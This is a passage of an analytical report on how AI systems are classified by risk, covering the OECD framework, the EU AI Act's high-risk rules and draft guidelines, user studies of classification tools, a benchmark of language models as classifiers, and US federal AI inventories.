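The OECD marked 13 of the 37 criteria as usable only "where objective and consistent information is available". It said inconsistent answers were a sign that people lacked detailed knowledge of the system. But the marks don't closely match the survey results. Data format, which had 66 percent average agreement, is marked, while autonomy is not.

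Autonomy is now defined by the human's role and has four levels. A system has no autonomy of action if it can't act on its own output, low autonomy if it acts once a human agrees, medium if it acts unless a human vetoes, and high if it acts without human involvement. This settles the argument about Caster, which has no autonomy of action because it only informs scientists. The new definition is an improvement because readers no longer have to distinguish a prediction from information. But the OECD doesn't apply it consistently in its own examples. It gives low autonomy to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, when people use it for creative writing, although a program that produces text for a writer to keep or discard seems to have no autonomy of action.

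CSET's other suggestions had mixed success:

- The OECD included a category for amateur users, which CSET had added for its survey.
- CSET wanted the framework to ask whether a decision is reversible. The OECD included this only as one possible answer to the question of whether people can opt out of a system's output.
- CSET advised asking only whether a system performs a critical function, since the framework already records its sector. The OECD kept critical sectors as a separate ground.
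- The OECD kept the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning, while acknowledging that readers may be able to infer it from the data criteria.

The OECD's main answer to the question of system boundaries is that the framework works best for a specific application. For example, the OECD could not fully classify GPT-3 until it had picked a use, and it notes that a creative-writing tool built on the model needs different treatment from one that gives medical advice. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore cannot apply many of the criteria until someone decides how the model will be used.

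The OECD intended the framework to support inventories of AI systems, more detailed schemes for particular sectors, risk assessment and incident reporting. Its report gives one example of actual use. Two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and a programme at the health institute NICE, were adapting the framework to help sort technologies for assessment. The framework's web page repeats these purposes but doesn't name any agency that uses it. Researchers still treat the framework as a reference point, as Rystrøm and colleagues did in their 2026 critique. This shows that it still influences how people design such schemes, but is little evidence of whether officials can apply it consistently.

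## How people classify systems under the EU AI Act and in US government inventories

Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a company that puts its system in the wrong category can break the law, whereas people in CSET's survey faced no consequences for choosing the wrong level. The Act bans some practices, places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, requires transparency for others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must manage the system's risks, document how it works, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible.

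### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples of both, including AI in robot-assisted surgery for the first and exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring for the second.

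Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human's assessment. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider makes the first decision about how to classify a system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment, which national market surveillance authorities supervise.

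Unlike CSET's frameworks, Article 6 does not require providers to choose a level of autonomy, which CSET's respondents found hardest to judge. Providers also don't usually rate impact on a scale, because legislators mostly assessed impact when they wrote the list in Annex III. People who used Frameworks B and C disagreed about credit scoring, but Annex III lists it, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The remaining difficulty is deciding whether a particular system matches an entry on the list.

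The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. Research on how people apply the categories has therefore had to rely on drafts, or on volunteers who were not yet under any obligation.

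### A decision tree for eight cases

The study of the Act most similar to CSET's experiment comes from Delft University of Technology. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked with AI to classify systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Seven of the 16 had a legal background. The study used the Commission's 2021 draft, which differs considerably from the final Act.

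The team chose eight cases. Four were "obvious" because the draft discussed them, such as a spam filter. The other four came from publications that described them as hard, such as software that assesses whether an offender will commit another crime. Each participant first classified four cases using only the relevant legal text, then the remaining four using a decision tree, a chart of 20 questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a category.

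The team scored accuracy only on the obvious cases. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Unlike Aiken's percentages, alpha allows for guessing. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

| Measure | Legal background, without → with tree | No legal background, without → with tree |
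|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 10 of 14 → 11 of 14 | 11 of 18 → 12 of 18 |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.45 |
| Agreement, hard cases | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.16 → −0.03 |
| Average time per case | 76 seconds → 133 seconds | 110 seconds → 80 seconds |

Hanif and colleagues' data don't support their claim that the tree substantially improves accuracy for people without legal training. Each group gained one correct answer, which raised the total from 21 of 32 to 23 of 32. If the tree made no difference, a gain of at least two would still occur about a third of the time.

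The time results are more convincing. All seven legal participants took longer with the tree, while seven of the nine others were faster. Everyone used the tree second, so practice may explain some of the time the others saved, but it can't explain why the lawyers slowed down. The lawyers may have already had a way of reaching an answer and had to replace it when they used the tree. All seven of them, and only one of the others, already knew the draft, so the study can't separate the effect of legal training from the effect of knowing the text.

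Agreement on the hard cases fell in both groups when they used the tree. Only about eight people judged each case, so the drop could be chance, but the tree's design is a plausible explanation. Its first question is whether a system could cause "significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values". One participant asked when harm becomes significant, and several with expertise in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited. The Act itself prohibits only specific practices, such as social scoring. An early mistake also does more damage in a tree than in a matrix like CSET's, where a wrong answer about autonomy doesn't affect the answer about impact.

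The expected answer could be doubtful even for a case that seemed obvious. Hanif and colleagues treated a system that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of the people who classified it with the tree chose limited risk. The 2021 draft listed emotion recognition as high-risk only for police and border authorities, and the team itself includes emotion recognition among the later changes to Annex III. Limited risk therefore seems the better reading of the draft, unless the system was also a medical device that needed independent assessment. Some of the people marked wrong may have read the text more closely than the researchers did, as may also have happened with Caster in CSET's survey.

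All 16 participants said the tree was helpful. Given the other results, that is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only whether users like a tool.

### Practitioners classifying their own systems

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people who had a real system to classify. The participants worked at a global company with more than 100,000 employees and used a web tool that turned the final text of the Act into a series of questions. The tool offered definitions, examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details. At least two researchers watched each of the first 11 participants through a shared screen. Another 67 people used the tool alone while it logged their clicks.

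Participants often found it hard to tell whether their product was an "AI system" under the AI Act. They also struggled with the term "safety component", partly because EU product laws define it in different ways. An engineer who knows the definition in the Machinery Regulation might apply it to the AI Act without noticing that the two differ.

Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about product law. To answer it, a person has to know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the system, and whether that law requires an independent assessment. Rewording the question wouldn't teach people this. A short explanation of each law would help, but the provider of a complicated product may still need a specialist.

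Some mistakes came from the Act's structure. When participants read the list of prohibited practices, several considered how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. CSET had told users of B and C to consider errors, and someone trained to do this could easily do it wrongly when applying a legal test about purpose.

People opened definitions and examples more often than any other help, which fits with CSET's respondents asking for clearer definitions and more examples. But opening an example doesn't mean that it led to the right answer. CSET's randomised test of the rubric is better evidence that keeping definitions in view improves accuracy, even if the improvement was small.

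The study also adds to CSET's finding that people lacked information about the example systems. Participants in Delft had only a sentence about each system and asked for more detail about its purpose, data and output. The company's employees struggled with the legal terms even though they were classifying systems they worked on. More information did help in that people were more confident when a system had a clear purpose than when it had many functions or was still in development.

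Each participant brought a different system, so Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure whether two people would classify the same one alike. They also didn't count how many answers were correct. Their conclusion that the tool supports "more consistent classification outcomes" is therefore not based on a measurement. They do report that some of the people they watched misclassified systems. Of the ten who answered a follow-up questionnaire, half agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help.

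### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The Commission has since tried to clarify both terms that caused trouble. In February 2025, after Schnitzer and colleagues had collected their data, it published guidelines on the definition of an AI system. In them, it confirmed that systems based on machine learning count, but excluded some others because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. The researchers point out that the Commission did not explain in the guidelines how limited that capacity has to be.

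Guidelines on the high-risk category took longer. The Commission had to provide them by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt, but it published only a draft, on 19 May 2026, and does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of those in product law, so a provider has to consult only one. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft requires a safety component in critical infrastructure to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes tools that only inform or optimise. One system in the company study estimates the voltage in local power grids. Under the draft it would probably count as informative, though an operator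 who relies on it to prevent an overload might see it as protective.

The exception for preparatory work raises a similar problem. Cuatrecasas explains that the draft does not count a system's work as preparatory if the system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. This distinction is similar to the one between medium and low autonomy that CSET's respondents had trouble with, and under the Act it can determine whether a provider has to comply with the high-risk rules.

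The draft is firmest about systems with many purposes. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If these materials present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk, particularly if the uses are feasible and foreseeable. A provider cannot avoid this by forbidding such uses in its terms of service if its marketing encourages them.

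Suppose two companies sell the same writing assistant. The first advertises it for any office task, and its customers could easily use it to rank job applicants. The second sells it only for writing product descriptions and excludes recruitment in all its materials. Under the draft, only the first company's version would be high-risk. If a customer of the second company turns the assistant into a recruitment tool, that customer can take on the provider's duties.

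The OECD could fully classify GPT-3 only after choosing a use for it. The Commission's draft provides a classification for general-purpose systems before anyone chooses a use, and leaves it to the provider to narrow the purpose. That should make these systems easier to classify, but an inspector will need to read the sales material as well as the technical description.

The draft has 451 numbered paragraphs, while CSET's rubrics each fit on a page. Much of the draft's length comes from examples, and people can use the Commission's website to look up just the uses that concern them. Hanif's and Schnitzer's teams finished collecting data before the draft came out, so their results can't show whether the draft helps.

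### The incentive to choose the lighter category

Unlike CSET's respondents, a provider has a reason to prefer one answer to another, because a lower category means less work. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call the likely result "risk hacking", in which a company picks the way of calculating risk that gives the answer it wants.

Their argument starts from the Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition does not specify what the probability refers to. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a year and harms a user in one of every 100,000. The provider could report a probability of 0.001 percent per conversation. A regulator who asks whether the chatbot will harm anyone this year would expect about ten cases and put the probability at almost 100 percent. Both calculations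 are correct. A provider that collects very little data might observe no harm and report a probability of zero.

Gasiola and colleagues propose that regulators ask for estimates under several interpretations. They also argue that the Act implies assessing severity before probability. CSET's impact scale similarly has people rate how bad the consequences could be before anyone considers how likely they are.

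The paper makes a legal and conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often companies do this. The opportunity is mainly in Article 6(3), where the provider judges whether a system on the list poses a significant risk. A company whose product is unlike anything on the list has little to gain from a clever calculation, and a provider that goes too far risks a penalty.

The incentive to choose a lighter category also makes agreement among providers less informative. If every provider chose the lighter category whenever the text was unclear, CSET's measures of consistency would show excellent agreement among them. The problem would appear only when inspectors classified the same systems.

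### Language models as classifiers

A company might also ask a language model to classify its system. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, built 339 scenarios to test how well models do this. They drew flowcharts of the Act's rules by hand and used them to write a prompt for each of four risk levels. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then generated the scenarios from these prompts. The correct answer for each scenario is the risk level its prompt asked for.

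The researchers then tried out a small model from the French company Mistral, which searched the Act for relevant articles before answering.

| Risk level | Scenarios | Share of these that the model found | Share correct when the model chose this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

Overall, it gave the expected answer for 71 percent of scenarios. Its main error was missing most of the minimal-risk systems, many of which it apparently classified as limited-risk. A provider would be tempted to make the opposite mistake and understate a system's risk.

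The scores for the two highest levels probably overstate the model's ability, because many scenarios make the category obvious. One describes a hidden-audio system that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". Real product descriptions aren't that explicit, especially when a company wrote them to sell the product. Some of the expected answers for the limited-risk level may also be wrong, because the researchers based that level partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems.

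Davvetas and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration and say that legal experts still need to check the scenarios. Stronger models would probably score higher, but a high score would show only that one model can recover the category another model assigned. To test whether a model applies the law correctly, lawyers would need to classify the scenarios independently.

### US federal inventories

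US agencies face the classification problem when they list their own uses of AI, as federal rules require. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but officials told GAO that one was not AI. The department acknowledged that its process for reviewing entries did not confirm whether they were AI.

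Frameworks A, B and C came out of CSET's discussions with this same department. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but the wrong one is an example of the mistake that CSET's non-AI examples were meant to catch, and the agency made it despite having full access to its own system.

Agencies also have to identify their more consequential uses of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget introduced a "high-impact" category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition combines CSET's two main dimensions, because an official has to judge how serious the effect is and how far the decision rests on the AI's output, which is close to CSET's question about autonomy. The GAO's review can't show whether officials apply "high-impact" consistently, because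 it predates the category and examined only whether a use was AI.
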